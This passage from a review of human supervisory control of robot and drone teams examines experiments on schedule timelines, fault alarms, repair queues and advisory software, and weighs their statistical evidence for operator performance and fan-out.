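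Mitchell and colleagues are cautious about generalizing the result. The software could highlight any number of conflicts and did not show how uncertain they were. A recommendation limited to the next five minutes might have worked much better.

### Wrong targets and abandoned aircraft

Operators occasionally received a chat message, with an alert sound, instructing them not to strike a particular target. In total, they struck such targets once in the light sessions and seven times in the heavy ones (p = 0.034). Each operator had roughly two chances to make this mistake in the light session and three in the heavy one, so the error rate rose from about 1 in 24 to about 1 in 5.

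The strikes were more common with the text table and the veto aid than with the two timelines, but there were only eight in all, and the differences between aids were far from significant (p = 0.878). Cummings and Mitchell see signs of automation bias with the veto aid, meaning that operators accepted what the software did without checking it against other information. They may be right, but a heavy workload could explain those mistakes just as well. Operators with the table had to order every shot themselves and made the most mistakes, which Mitchell and colleagues attribute to a heavy workload and a habit of scanning the screens in a fixed pattern.

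Operators with the veto aid correctly stopped an attack 13 times, but they used the veto box in only five of those cases. In the other eight, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. They were acting on the message from their commanders and did not wait for the countdown. The 30-second veto was therefore not the main safeguard, even in the group that had it. A later section covers other experiments on consent and veto, which focus more on what happens when the automation itself is wrong.

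The score barely reflects these errors. According to *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control* (Brzezinski and Cummings, 2006), an operator lost 45 points before scaling for striking the wrong target, the same number that an average correct strike earned. An operator could hit a friendly position, destroy one extra enemy target and finish with the same score. This makes the score a poor guide to which aid is best for a weapon system, and Cummings and Mitchell conclude that automatic firing with a veto may be unacceptable in such a system even if it raises performance. They think it may suit reconnaissance, where a mistaken action has less serious consequences.

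In some sessions with a heavy workload, operators could no longer keep up with all four aircraft. Some stopped managing one or more aircraft and concentrated on the rest, while others kept trying to manage all four. Mitchell and colleagues describe one session of each kind step by step.

In the first case, a new target appeared and the operator could not work out a route for aircraft 2. After several wrong attempts, he gave up and left the aircraft circling for more than seven minutes, so it missed its three remaining targets. Two of the other aircraft stayed close to the best possible routes throughout.

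In the second session, the operator took almost five minutes to notice that aircraft 2 had stopped following its plan. He tried to rescue its later targets while supervising the other three aircraft. Meanwhile, he left aircraft 3 circling for several minutes and then sent it through a hazard area, and aircraft 1 and 4 missed targets. He missed six targets in all. Once he gave up on aircraft 2, he supervised the other three much better.

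This is as close as the experiment comes to varying the team size. For a few minutes these operators had a fan-out below four, and the one who accepted it sooner did better. Two sessions are too few to establish a rule, and an operator who drops an aircraft early may simply be the better operator. None of the four aids helped overloaded operators decide which aircraft to abandon and when, but an aid that did might be more useful than one that helps them improve the schedule. In the RESCU experiments described earlier, most operators likewise kept using more robots than was good for their score.

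### A preview of what a delay would do

The MIT group redesigned the highlighted timeline for the second experiment. They removed the dimming and marked conflicts with a dashed outline. A bar above the delay button now showed whether a request had a low, medium or high chance of approval. They replaced the recommendation with StarVis, a shape for each aircraft.

The shape is a grey rectangle when the aircraft has no schedule problems in the next 15 minutes. Triangles grow out of it when problems arise, on the left half for late arrivals and on the right half for conflicts. Triangles at the top are for high-priority targets, those at the side for medium-priority and those at the bottom for low-priority. The taller the triangle, the more targets are involved. An operator can compare four shapes at a glance and see which aircraft has the most trouble.

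A list beside the shapes shows the targets with problems, each with a checkbox. When the operator ticks a box, the display previews what would happen if they requested a delay for that target and got it. Yellow triangles show problems that the delay would create, and triangles split between grey and yellow show existing problems that would remain. The preview supplies the information that was missing from the highlighted timeline, but it does not recommend anything.

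Cummings and colleagues give an example with a medium-priority target called T-11M. The aircraft is already going to be late for one low-priority target and has three targets in conflicts. The operator ticks T-11M:

| Problem on this aircraft's schedule | Now | If T-11M moves back |
|---|---|---|
| Late for a high-priority target | 0 | 1 |
| Late for a low-priority target | 1 | 1 |
| Medium-priority target in a conflict | 1 | 1 |
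| Low-priority targets in a conflict | 2 | 1 |

The delay would remove one conflict, and someone using the highlighted timeline might well have requested it for that reason. But the total number of problems would stay at four, and the aircraft would be late for a high-priority target, so the operator should leave T-11M where it is.

The researchers built two versions of this preview. In the one-vehicle version, ticking T-11M changes only the shape for the aircraft assigned to it, so the operator has to check only that shape to see the new triangle for a high-priority late arrival. The operator can also tick a target on another aircraft and compare the two options side by side.

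The all-vehicle version lists the targets of all four aircraft together, and ticking T-11M may change all four shapes. Suppose T-11M conflicts with a target of aircraft 2, and its new time would conflict with a target of aircraft 3 instead. One of aircraft 2's triangles no longer applies, a yellow one appears for aircraft 3, and the aircraft that is to attack T-11M still has its new late arrival. This information is all correct and relevant, but the operator has to read three shapes to reach the answer already available from one. The operator can also tick several targets to see their combined effect, but the result depends on the order in which they request the delays.

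Fifteen students and young professionals, none with military experience, took part in the test. Five had a timeline alone, five had the one-vehicle version and five had the all-vehicle version. They did the same light and heavy sessions as the first group.

People with the one-vehicle version scored higher than people with only the timeline, and also higher than people with the all-vehicle version. The all-vehicle version was no better than the timeline alone. Cummings and Brzezinski report these results with a score that deducts points for every delay request, which favours any display that discourages requests. Brzezinski and Cummings also give the original score without that deduction:

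| Comparison | p, requests not penalised | p, requests penalised |
|---|---|---|
| One-vehicle version against timeline alone | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| One-vehicle against all-vehicle version | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| All-vehicle version against timeline alone | 0.482 | 0.903 |

The advantage of the one-vehicle version is smaller without the penalty, but it remains. This evidence is firmer than the first experiment's because the overall effect of the display was clear (p = 0.004 without the penalty) and appeared in both light and heavy sessions. People with the one-vehicle version also kept high awareness ratings in the heavy session, while the other two groups' ratings fell sharply. No one with the one-vehicle version struck a wrong target, but the other groups made so few such strikes that the difference was not significant.

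Operators with the all-vehicle version spent considerable effort reading it. They ticked and unticked the same box to see what had changed an average of 18.2 times, compared with 8.7 times for operators with the one-vehicle version. They also reported a higher workload, though that difference was marginal (p = 0.052).

Across all three displays, operators who prevented more late arrivals had higher scores (a correlation of about 0.55), while those who resolved more conflicts had somewhat lower ones (about −0.37). The MIT group also tested a simpler bar chart called BarVis, which left out conflicts and showed only late arrivals. Cummings and Brzezinski report that operators did better with the one-vehicle StarVis, so information about conflicts is apparently of some use, provided that it does not dominate the screen.

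It is less clear that the one-vehicle preview itself produced the higher scores. The best performer in the experiment had this version but said afterwards that they hardly used it and had worked out the same things mentally. With five people in a group, a couple of naturally good schedulers would make any display look effective. Brzezinski and Cummings take the remark as a sign that the display matched the way people think about the task. That is possible, but one would expect the same remark if the display had made no difference to that person.

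Cummings and colleagues compare the two experiments and conclude that neither version of StarVis caused the earlier fixation on distant conflicts. The second experiment does not show directly that StarVis removed this fixation, because no group in it used the old highlighted timeline. The participants also differed between the experiments, and all three displays in the second had the new bar showing the chance of approval.

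There is also no evidence that StarVis would let someone supervise more aircraft, since both experiments kept the number at four. In the second, operators answered chat questions about equally fast with all three displays (p = 0.631), so the one-vehicle version improved performance without measurably freeing attention. That version might become harder to use with more aircraft, since each one adds another shape to read. The all-vehicle version would probably be affected more, because each previewed delay could change more shapes.

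### Timelines at the Air Force Research Laboratory

The MIT experiments assumed a basic timeline layout without testing it. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes how researchers for the US Air Force tested some layout choices separately. The researchers used slides and short video clips instead of a full simulator, so they could try out a format before anyone had to program it.

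In a test comparing horizontal and vertical timelines, people answered questions with similar speed and accuracy using either layout, and most preferred the horizontal one. A vertical layout places the vehicles side by side, so an operator can read across the screen to see what all of them will be doing at a given moment, which should make conflicts easier to spot. Ruff and Calhoun identified some tasks that would benefit from a vertical layout, and they suggest testing whether operators should be able to switch between the two.

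A second test compared two ways of showing the passage of time. In one format, the schedule slid from right to left past a fixed line marking the present, while in the other, the line moved across a stationary schedule. People watched both formats at two speeds and answered questions about them. They did best when the schedule moved at the faster speed, and the advantage was greatest for questions that involved planning. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that seeing events move past a fixed point makes it easier to judge how far apart they are.

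These participants only had to read the timeline. Ruff and Calhoun point out that a real operator also has to inspect camera images, talk to other people and watch a map. This matters because the MIT results show that an easy-to-read timeline can hold an operator's attention for too long.

The Air Force group therefore built a working timeline into Vigilant Spirit, a realistic control station for several uncrewed vehicles. Bars at the top of the timeline window represent pending surveillance missions, and four coloured bars below represent the vehicles. The operator can assign a mission by dragging it onto a vehicle's bar, and can also send a vehicle back for fuel from the same window. In MAUVE, an operator who spotted a problem on the timeline had to go to the other screen to change the route or request a delay. The Air Force design lets the operator carry out more of the response in the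 window that shows the warning, which should shorten interactions but gives the operator another reason not to look at the map.

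## Alarm lists and queues that set the order of work

A timeline is useful only when there is a plan to display, and no plan can show in advance when a robot searching a damaged building will get stuck. The operator has to spot the stopped robot on a map or in a camera image, unless the robot detects the fault and raises an alarm. Such alarms could shorten the unnoticed waits, which made up most of the waiting time in Cummings and Mitchell's recordings.

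### The operator as a server

When robots report their own faults, researchers can treat the operator and the robots as a queue. Each report is a job, the repair time is its length, and the operator is the server, who handles one job at a time. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, apply this model to robots that work independently, where the operator's total effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. The model does not fit two robots pushing a box together, because correcting one robot's push gives the operator more work to do on the other.

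The alarm saves the time an operator would otherwise spend checking robots that are working normally. The queueing model suggests that software could also save time by choosing which robot the operator repairs first.

Suppose three robots report faults at the same moment and need repairs of 20, 60 and 120 seconds. The operator needs 200 seconds for all three in any order, but the robots' waits differ:

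| Order of repairs | Waits before each repair starts | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 60, 120 s | 0, 20 and 80 s | 33 s |
| 60, 20, 120 s | 0, 60 and 80 s | 47 s |
| 120, 60, 20 s | 0, 120 and 180 s | 100 s |

If an operator picked at random, the average wait would be 67 seconds. The order matters because each repair delays every robot behind it. The 120-second repair adds 120 seconds to the wait of two other robots if it comes first, and adds nothing if it comes last. Whenever a longer repair is directly ahead of a shorter one, swapping them reduces the total wait by the difference in their lengths. Repeating such swaps until none is left sorts the repairs from shortest to longest, so no other order gives a lower average wait.

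This rule, called shortest job first, has no effect when all repairs take equally long. With three 60-second repairs, the average wait before a repair starts is 60 seconds in any order. The rule also leaves out how much a fault matters. Sycara and Lewis compare a robot that has rolled over, which takes a long time to right and cannot work until then, with one that keeps exploring ground the team has already covered, which is quick to correct and still somewhat useful. Suppose the first repair takes 120 seconds and the second 60, and the second robot does three quarters of its normal work until its repair is finished. Correcting the second robot first, as the rule requires, loses the equivalent of 195 seconds of one robot's work, while starting with the overturned robot loses only 165.

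Faults also rarely arrive together. Mau and Dolan, in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, work out when an operator should break off one repair to start another, assuming that an interrupted repair has to begin again from scratch. If the current repair takes a₁ seconds in total, the new one takes a₂, and the new report arrives t seconds after the operator began, switching reduces total downtime when

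a₂ + 2t < a₁

The time t counts twice because switching wastes t seconds of work on the first robot, and because the new robot arrived t seconds into that repair, so switching saves it t seconds less waiting. An operator who is 20 seconds into a 120-second repair should switch to a new 60-second job, since 60 + 40 is less than 120. After 35 seconds the operator should finish the first repair, since 60 + 70 is more than 120.

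Mau and Dolan tested a scheduling rule based on this inequality in simulations with 25 robots and no human participants. Each robot reported one fault at a random time within a neglect time of 180 time units, and the repairs averaged 5, 25 or 45 units. Within that period, the simulated operator repaired an average of 6.60 robots when it handled faults in order of arrival and 11.06 when it used the scheduling rule. When all the repairs took about 15 units, the rule made little difference (11.55 robots against 10.88).

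Mau and Dolan conclude that good scheduling lets one person supervise more robots than the fan-out equation predicts. However, their count overstates how many, because it rises when the operator does the quick repairs and leaves the slow ones, and robots whose repairs take 45 units are still idle at the end. They acknowledge that long repairs may wait a very long time when many robots are queued. Their simulation also assumes that the repair times are known and that the operator follows the recommended order.

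### The attention scheduling hypothesis

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues use the name "attention scheduling hypothesis" for the idea that software can direct a person's attention to a particular robot without any loss of mental efficiency. Scheduling methods from computing would fully benefit human operators only if this were true. Unlike a server in a computer network, which can switch to any job on command, a person has to regain context first and may be in the middle of something else.

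Alarm panels in nuclear power plants and aircraft cockpits typically show every alarm and let people decide what to handle first. A robot operator with the same freedom can finish marking a victim before turning to a fault, or choose a second fault that resembles the one just repaired. These advantages might outweigh the benefit of a queue that sets a mathematically better order.

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested the hypothesis in two experiments with simulated search-and-rescue robots. The hypothesis implies that if all faults take equally long to repair, a forced queue should work as well as an open alarm list, because the repair order makes no difference. If repair times vary, a queue that shows the shortest job first should work better than an open list, unless operators using the list choose the shortest jobs first.

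In both experiments, wheeled robots followed preset routes through an office building full of furniture while the operator watched small live images from their cameras. An operator who saw a victim had to select the robot, find it on the map, work out which way its camera was pointing, estimate where the victim was and mark the spot. Each robot developed a fault at certain points on its route, and the operator had to drive it by hand to the next point on the route, where it resumed searching on its own.

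The open list was a panel with a tile for every robot, coloured green if the robot was working normally, yellow if it had a fault and white if the operator was driving it. Each tile gave a short description of any problem. The forced queue showed one faulty robot, and the next alarm appeared only after the operator had repaired that robot or pressed a "Dead" button to write it off. The operator could still select other robots to look for victims.

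### Six robots with equal faults

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, first reported the experiment with equal faults. Thirty-one people without experience of robot control took part, and a computer crash left usable data from 30. After 15 minutes of training, each person supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions, one without alarms, one with the open list and one with a queue that showed faults in order of arrival. The order of the sessions varied. Lewis and colleagues give these averages:

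| Measure | No alarms | Open list | First-come queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time from a fault to selecting the robot | 1,210 s | 933 s | 1,120 s |
| Total time from a victim's appearance to selecting the robot | 1,559 s | 1,303 s | 1,548 s |
| Total neglect time | 1,629 s | 1,741 s | 1,887 s |

The totals can exceed the 900 seconds of a session because they add up the times for all six robots. Faulty robots went unattended for 23% less time with the open list than with no alarms (p = 0.021). The first-come queue's total was between the other two and did not differ reliably from either.

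The open list also helped operators respond faster to victims, even though victims never triggered an alarm. Operators probably spent less time checking whether robots were moving and more time looking at the camera images. The first-come queue did not have this benefit, and people using it were significantly slower to reach victims than people using the open list (p = 0.041). The queue showed only one alarm at a time, so operators could not tell whether the other five robots were working and may have kept checking them.

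These results contradict the prediction that the two displays would perform equally well. However, operators found about the same number of victims and covered about the same area in all three conditions, and their NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ significantly.

Neglect time was longest with the first-come queue. In the fan-out equation, longer neglect time raises the estimate of how many robots one person can supervise, but part of that neglect may have come from operators overlooking robots.

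Accounts of the experiment disagree about how quickly operators marked a victim after selecting the robot. Lewis and colleagues give averages of 17.56 seconds with the open list, 16 with the first-come queue and 14.91 without alarms, and describe the open list as the slowest. Their summary table, however, shows the open list as faster than no alarms. The abstract of the original report mentions faster detection of faults and victims with the open list, but no gain in marking speed. The averages are more informative than the table and suggest that operators took slightly longer with the open list. But the test across all three displays found no reliable difference (p = 0.212), so the experiment is poor evidence that an open list either improves or harms situation awareness.

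### Eight robots with unequal faults

In the next experiment, reported in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) introduced four kinds of fault. A robot could get stuck against an obstacle, its camera image could freeze, it could respond to commands two to three seconds late, or its position on the map could stop updating. In a preliminary test, ten people repaired each kind of fault while controlling one robot at a time. Stuck robots and frozen cameras took the least time to repair, and delayed controls took longer. Map positions that had stopped updating took the longest because people used the map to guide the robot to its next point.

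The software could then offer a shortest-first queue based on the type of fault. Another 30 people each supervised eight robots in three 15-minute sessions, using the open list, the first-come queue and the shortest-first queue. The researchers told them that finding victims was the main task and repairing robots was secondary.

| Average per session | Open list | First-come queue | Shortest-first queue |
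|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| False marks | 1.13 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking the victim | 389 s | 583 s | 478 s |
| Distance travelled by the robots | 321 m | 293 m | 310 m |

A missed victim is one that appeared in a robot's camera image but was not marked. A false mark is a mark placed more than two metres from any victim, or a repeated mark for the same victim. The marking times are presumably totals for the session, since marking a single victim took about 15 seconds in the six-robot experiment.

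The shortest-first queue was meant to increase repairs, but operators using it did not repair more robots than those with the open list. Operators with the open list repaired significantly more robots than those with the first-come queue (p = 0.003). Operators with the shortest-first queue repaired about 1.3 more robots per session than those with the first-come queue, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). According to Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, operators with the open list did not follow the shortest-first rule, yet they did at least as well with an order that should have been worse.

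Operators missed clearly fewer victims with the forced queues, and all three displays differed significantly on this measure. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing which robot to repair from an open list leaves people less attention for the camera images. Another possible reason is that robots travelled slightly further with the open list, so more victims may have passed in front of their cameras. The difference in distance was not statistically significant, but operators found about the same number of victims with every display, as one would expect if they did not examine the extra images.

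The first-come queue had the fewest missed victims but the most false marks. Its users may have marked victims more readily, including ones they had located badly or already marked. They also took longer to place a mark than people with the open list (p = 0.002), which Lewis and colleagues interpret as poorer situation awareness. Overall workload ratings again did not differ, but on the separate frustration scale, people rated the open list, which let them choose for themselves, as more frustrating than either queue.

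Members of the research group have drawn different conclusions from these data. In 2012 Chien and colleagues concluded that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively, because the shortest-first queue was never the worst display and was statistically indistinguishable from the best on every measure except missed victims. Lewis and colleagues later concluded that the two experiments together did not confirm the attention scheduling hypothesis. The favourable conclusion depends largely on comparing shortest-first with first-come, which shows at most that a sensible forced order is better than an arbitrary one. A designer choosing between a forced queue and an open list needs to compare those two directly, and in that comparison the queue reduced missed victims but did not increase repairs.

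The comparison between the shortest-first and first-come queues is hard to interpret. Lewis and colleagues point out that a shortest-first queue tends to group faults of the same kind, so the operator can repeat one repair method several times before changing to another. This grouping could explain some of its advantage over the first-come queue. A longest-first queue would group faults in the same way but make the average wait as long as possible, so including one would have helped to separate the effect of grouping from the effect of shorter waits.

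### Why directed attention fell short

Lewis and colleagues consider two ways a forced queue might make switching between robots harder. People may switch less efficiently when they have not chosen the next task, or the software may send them to robots far apart in the building, so that they have to learn new surroundings each time.

In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested the second idea by measuring the straight-line distance between each robot an operator selected and the one selected before it. They reasoned that nearby robots are more likely to share landmarks. If distance caused the problem, the distances should have been longer with the forced queues.

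| Average distance between successive robots | No alarms | Open list | First-come queue | Shortest-first queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-robot experiment | 21.4 | 23.1 | 22.7 | not used |
| Eight-robot experiment | not used | 42.6 | 45.4 | 43.0 |

In the six-robot experiment, both alarm displays led to longer jumps than having no alarms, but they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.457). The eight-robot experiment found no significant differences (p = 0.177). The paper's abstract suggests that proximity may play a role, but its data do not support this. The analysis is somewhat coarse because it combines selections made to look for victims with those made to repair faults. Even so, it would be hard to attribute the first-come queue's poor results in the six-robot experiment to distance, because jumps there were, if anything, slightly longer with the open list.

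The remaining explanation is the loss of choice, which neither experiment tested directly. *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) summarises laboratory research in which people responded more slowly and made more errors when they changed tasks than when they repeated one. But operators with an open list also have to switch between robots, so the explanation holds only if switching on command impairs performance more than switching by choice. These experiments did not measure the two separately. In the eight-robot experiment, the time between selecting a faulty robot and finishing the repair did not differ between displays, so there is no sign that operators took longer over repairs the software had chosen.

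Another search-and-rescue experiment also suggests that forcing people to switch robots does not greatly reduce performance. *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots* describes 48 people who worked in pairs with 24 robots. When someone spent too long on one robot, the software either suggested moving to another or forced the change. This guidance neither raised nor lowered performance. However, interrupting people who have spent a long time on one robot may be less disruptive than setting the order of every repair.

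Lewis and colleagues also note that operators may have ignored the queue when it conflicted with their own plans. Suppose an operator is marking a victim when a robot loses its map position, which is slow to repair, and a second robot then gets stuck. With an open list, the operator can finish marking, free the stuck robot and leave the slow repair for later. With a first-come queue, the second alarm stays hidden until the operator repairs the first robot or abandons it. Postponing one repair therefore delays the discovery of every later fault, even if switching between robots takes no time or effort.

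The forced queues both hid alarms from operators and took away their choice of which to handle, so the experiments cannot show which loss mattered more. An additional display that showed all the alarms and marked the robot with the shortest repair could have separated the two effects. If operators did well with it, the forced queue's main fault would be that it hides alarms, and designers could keep the scheduling rule. Lewis and colleagues still consider scheduling promising under heavy time pressure, when people tend to defer more to automation and choosing among many alarms becomes harder.

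### Alarms and fan-out

Neither experiment measured fan-out, because each used only one team size. Comparing the six-robot and eight-robot results would not isolate the effect of team size, because the researchers also changed the faults, the training and the set of displays.

The six-robot experiment gives a rough idea of the saving to expect. The open list removed 277 seconds of unattended faults from a 900-second session, so on average about 0.3 fewer robots were faulty and unattended at any moment. In the earlier invented example, a 23% cut in waiting would raise the fan-out from 3.5 to 3.8. An aid with an effect of this size would not usually let an operator take on another robot, although it might with a larger team in which unnoticed faults are more common.

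Operators' ability to examine images, rather than repairs, may have limited the number of robots. With eight robots, operators missed between 11 and 15 victims that had appeared on their screens, whichever display they used. A ninth robot would have added more images when they were already failing to examine them all. Sycara cites a similar problem with the Predator, a large US military drone, where interpreting the information took 77% of the human effort.

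Sycara describes a different kind of queue for this part of the work. Software estimates how much of the map each camera image shows, puts the image with the most new coverage first, and then discounts that area when scoring the rest. Ten still images from six 15-minute videos covered 70% of the area, and 100 images covered 99%. Operators made significantly fewer errors with the image queue, and their performance did not suffer. Sycara concludes that the queue would let one operator supervise more robots without being overloaded. This is plausible because the queue reduces work that the alarms did not reduce, but the experiment compared two displays and did not compare teams of different sizes.

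*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) did vary the team size. Novices tried to keep three or six simulated robots on their planned routes, with and without warnings in a list beside the map. Participants were more likely to fixate on warnings when the list showed them, much as operators in the MIT experiment had fixated on highlighted conflicts. But another robot went off course every five seconds in both team sizes, so each robot in the larger team caused half as many problems. Participants supervising six robots therefore had more places to look but no more faults to correct. In a real fleet, each additional robot normally brings its own faults, so an experiment on alarms and fan-out would have to let the number of faults grow with the team.

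## Software that advises which robot to attend to next

The shortest-first queue in the previous section ranked robots only by repair time, not by what each robot could do for the mission afterwards. In RESCU, the simulator in which robots fetch objects from a building, sending an idle robot back inside is useful in the third minute but usually a mistake in the last, although it takes the operator the same amount of time in both. Crandall and colleagues therefore simulated whole missions under different priority orders and recommended the order with the best result.

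### Finding a priority order by simulation

The model has four parts, estimated from recordings of people supervising eight robots in the earlier RESCU study. The first two describe how a robot's state changes while the operator works with it, including how long the interaction lasts, and how its state changes when the operator leaves it alone. The other two describe how long the operator takes to decide which robot to help next, and how likely the operator is to choose each robot in a given situation. A program uses them to simulate a mission event by event. It chooses a robot, draws a length and an outcome for the interaction, updates the other robots and repeats until the eight-minute mission ends.

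Crandall and colleagues looked for better choices by replacing the recorded ones with a fixed rule and rerunning the simulation. Each rule ranked the states a robot could be in, such as waiting for a destination or ready to pick up an object. Robots making good progress always came last, which left four states to rank and 24 possible rankings. Using a separate ranking for each of the mission's eight minutes gives 24⁸ possible plans, or about 110 billion.

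That is too many to simulate, so they used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates over many generations. Each generation had 35 plans. The algorithm carried over the two best from the previous generation and made the rest by altering or combining that generation's plans, favouring those with high scores.

The winning plan gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes, when real operators had sent in too many. From the second minute to the fifth, it put less weight on changing routes and more on jobs that robots could not do alone. It also gave route changes high priority in the first minute, though Crandall and colleagues could not see why that would help. According to the model, operators with eight robots who followed the plan would collect more than one extra object per mission, lose fewer than half as many robots and score nearly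 three points more.

The prediction assumes that people behave the same way when the order changes, so the simulated operator needs no more time with a robot the software chose than with one they chose themselves. When Crandall and colleagues halved or doubled the time needed to choose a robot, the plan was still the best they could find, although the predicted score changed considerably. Large changes in the time needed for the map search made other plans better, so unusually fast or slow searchers would need different advice.

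### Recommended and dictated choices in RESCU

Crandall and colleagues then tested the plan on 12 students and postdoctoral researchers who had never used RESCU. Each participant supervised eight robots in three missions, in varying order, and practised with each display before the test mission.

The manual display listed the robots, with a message beside each one about its likely next job, and operators chose from the list. The guided display was the same list with the plan's recommended robots highlighted in orange, and operators could still choose any robot. With the automatic display, operators pressed a "Next" button and the software chose the robot. They could reject a robot by unticking a box beside its name.

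Average scores were somewhat lower with the automatic display than with the other two, but the differences could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.609). With automatic selection, operators collected significantly fewer objects than the model had predicted and lost more than twice as many robots as predicted.

Much of the model's error came from its assumption about behaviour. Interactions took about 1.6 seconds longer with the automatic display than with the manual one, and about 1.0 second longer than with the guided one, apparently because operators had to work out what was happening with a robot they had not chosen. Olsen and Goodrich had warned that regaining context would take time. In a mission with 40 interactions, an extra 1.6 seconds on each would take up 64 of the 480 seconds. The model matched the results once it included these longer interactions.

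The guided display's highlighting changed only roughly one choice in ten. Operators' choices matched the plan about 50% of the time with the manual display, which did not show the plan, and about 60% with the guided one. Random choices would have matched 30% of the time. Because the change was so small, the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if people willingly followed such advice most of the time.

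Eight of the 12 participants liked the guided display best, and eight liked the automatic one least. Many were frustrated that they could not go to the robot they wanted. Yet participants rated their workload lower with the automatic display than with the manual one (p = 0.020) or the guided one (p = 0.002). Three quarters did not think the recommendations were ideal or important, although several said the highlighting drew their attention to a robot they might have missed.

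Crandall and colleagues conclude that a model should guide operators' choice of robot rather than make it for them. The scores do not establish this, since operators did not do significantly better with guidance than with automatic selection or no advice. With 12 people, the study could have missed a real difference. The statistical test also treated the 36 missions as if each had been done by a different person, which lost the advantage of having everyone try all three displays.

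The better argument for guidance is that models are fragile, and an operator can override a bad recommendation only if the software allows it. A more sensitive mouse wheel was enough to disrupt this model, as described earlier. The ability to override matters most in long missions where mistakes have serious consequences. For fan-out, however, the lower workload with automatic selection favours dictating, because an operator with attention to spare might be able to supervise another robot. The study did not test this, as everyone had eight robots throughout.

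### An adviser that looks ahead

Advice improved performance in experiments that Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues reported in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (2017). Their software recommended one job at a time, on the screen and through a recorded voice, and operators could ignore the advice or turn it off. In a simulated warehouse, ten robots carried goods to packing stations while one person packed the orders, cleared fallen products from the floor and dealt with stuck robots.

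For each available job, the software estimates how long an average operator would take and how many orders per minute the warehouse would complete during and after the job. Suppose ten minutes remain and the warehouse is completing 1.5 orders per minute. Clearing an obstacle takes one minute and raises the rate to 2, for a total of 1.5 + 9 × 2 = 19.5 orders. Restarting a robot takes half a minute and raises the rate to 1.8, for a total of 0.75 + 9.5 × 1.8 = 17.85 orders. The software recommends clearing the obstacle, even though it takes longer.

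This calculation looks one job ahead. A two-step adviser also considers the best job to do next, and a three-step adviser the one after that. Four steps took too long to calculate during a session. Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated the completion rates from 150 hours of simulation without an operator, and the job times from sessions with 30 students. A different group of 30 people took part in each of three comparisons:

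| Comparison | Average orders filled, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| No advice against one step ahead | 22 against 24 |
| One step against two steps | 23.8 against 25 |
| Two steps against three steps | 18.4 against 21.2 |

All three differences were significant (p < 0.05). The participants in the last row, unlike the others, were not computer science students, and they worked with a different sequence of orders and faults, so their lower numbers do not mean that looking further ahead did harm.

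Operators did most of what the software recommended. In the comparison of one and two steps, they followed 91.6% of the one-step advice and 80.6% of the two-step advice, even though the two-step adviser was better. In the last comparison, they followed more than 98% of the advice from either adviser. These figures overstate the influence of the advice, because they include jobs that people would have done anyway. In RESCU, half of the operators' choices matched advice they had not seen. Workload ratings did not differ significantly with and without advice, and nobody turned the adviser off.

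Following advice helps only if the advice is good. To measure job times, Rosenfeld and colleagues had used a crude adviser that listed jobs in the order they arose, and had paid students to obey it. Those students filled fewer than eight orders on average. The later sessions differed in payment and practice, so the comparison is loose, but the gap in orders filled is very large.

The same researchers tested advice in search and rescue with 44 people, who each supervised ten robots twice, a week apart, once with advice and once without. Thirty-two worked in simulation, half in an office building and half in a factory yard from a computer game. The other 12 supervised real robots that searched an office floor for green objects for 15 minutes. The researchers scheduled faults in advance, about eight per session with the real robots. Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2015), in an earlier paper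 with the same title, reported that the adviser significantly improved team performance and operators' satisfaction. Looking one step ahead was enough, because deeper searches gave the same advice in more than 95% of the cases they examined.

Of the experiments on attention advice, these give the best evidence that it helps real operators. They do not show that it raises fan-out, because the team always had ten robots. Some of the advice was about packing an order or spreading the robots out, not which robot to help, so the gains came from a broader kind of aid than RESCU's highlighted list.

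### Learning from the operator's own choices

Crandall and Rosenfeld and their colleagues had to specify what counts as success. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) instead infer what the operator considers important. They observe the choices a person makes when managing few enough robots to monitor at once, then use those choices to select robots for the same person in a larger team.

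Their model gives each robot a score for how useful it would be to take control of it, based on the robot's current state. The chance that the operator chooses robot i is

probability of choosing i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all robots

A small neural network is trained to assign each robot a score, with the scores set to make the operator's observed choices as likely as possible. If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities that the operator will choose them are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. With a larger team, the software calculates every robot's score and switches the operator to the robot with the highest one.

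The formula treats each choice as a comparison. A robot that the operator passed over may still have needed help, only less urgently than the one chosen. Swamy and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simulated operator, a program trained to play the game well. After learning from choices among four robots, their model picked the robot that the simulated operator's true scores ranked highest out of 12 in 79% of cases. A simpler model, which treated every robot passed over as one that needed no help, did so in 32%.

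Twelve people then tried the method in a video game where robots crossed three linked rooms, avoiding hazards and collecting health packs. Each participant first trained the robots by correcting one robot's moves, and then managed four robots while the software learned their preferences. Finally, they managed 12 robots, sometimes choosing the next robot themselves and sometimes letting the software switch them to a new one every 15 time steps. The team performed significantly better when the software chose (p < 0.001).

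Participants guiding 12 robots also felt more successful with automatic selection, though still not particularly successful. They rated their success at 3.92 out of 7 with it and 2.25 without it. After they saw their actual results, the ratings were 3.25 and 2.92, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.37).

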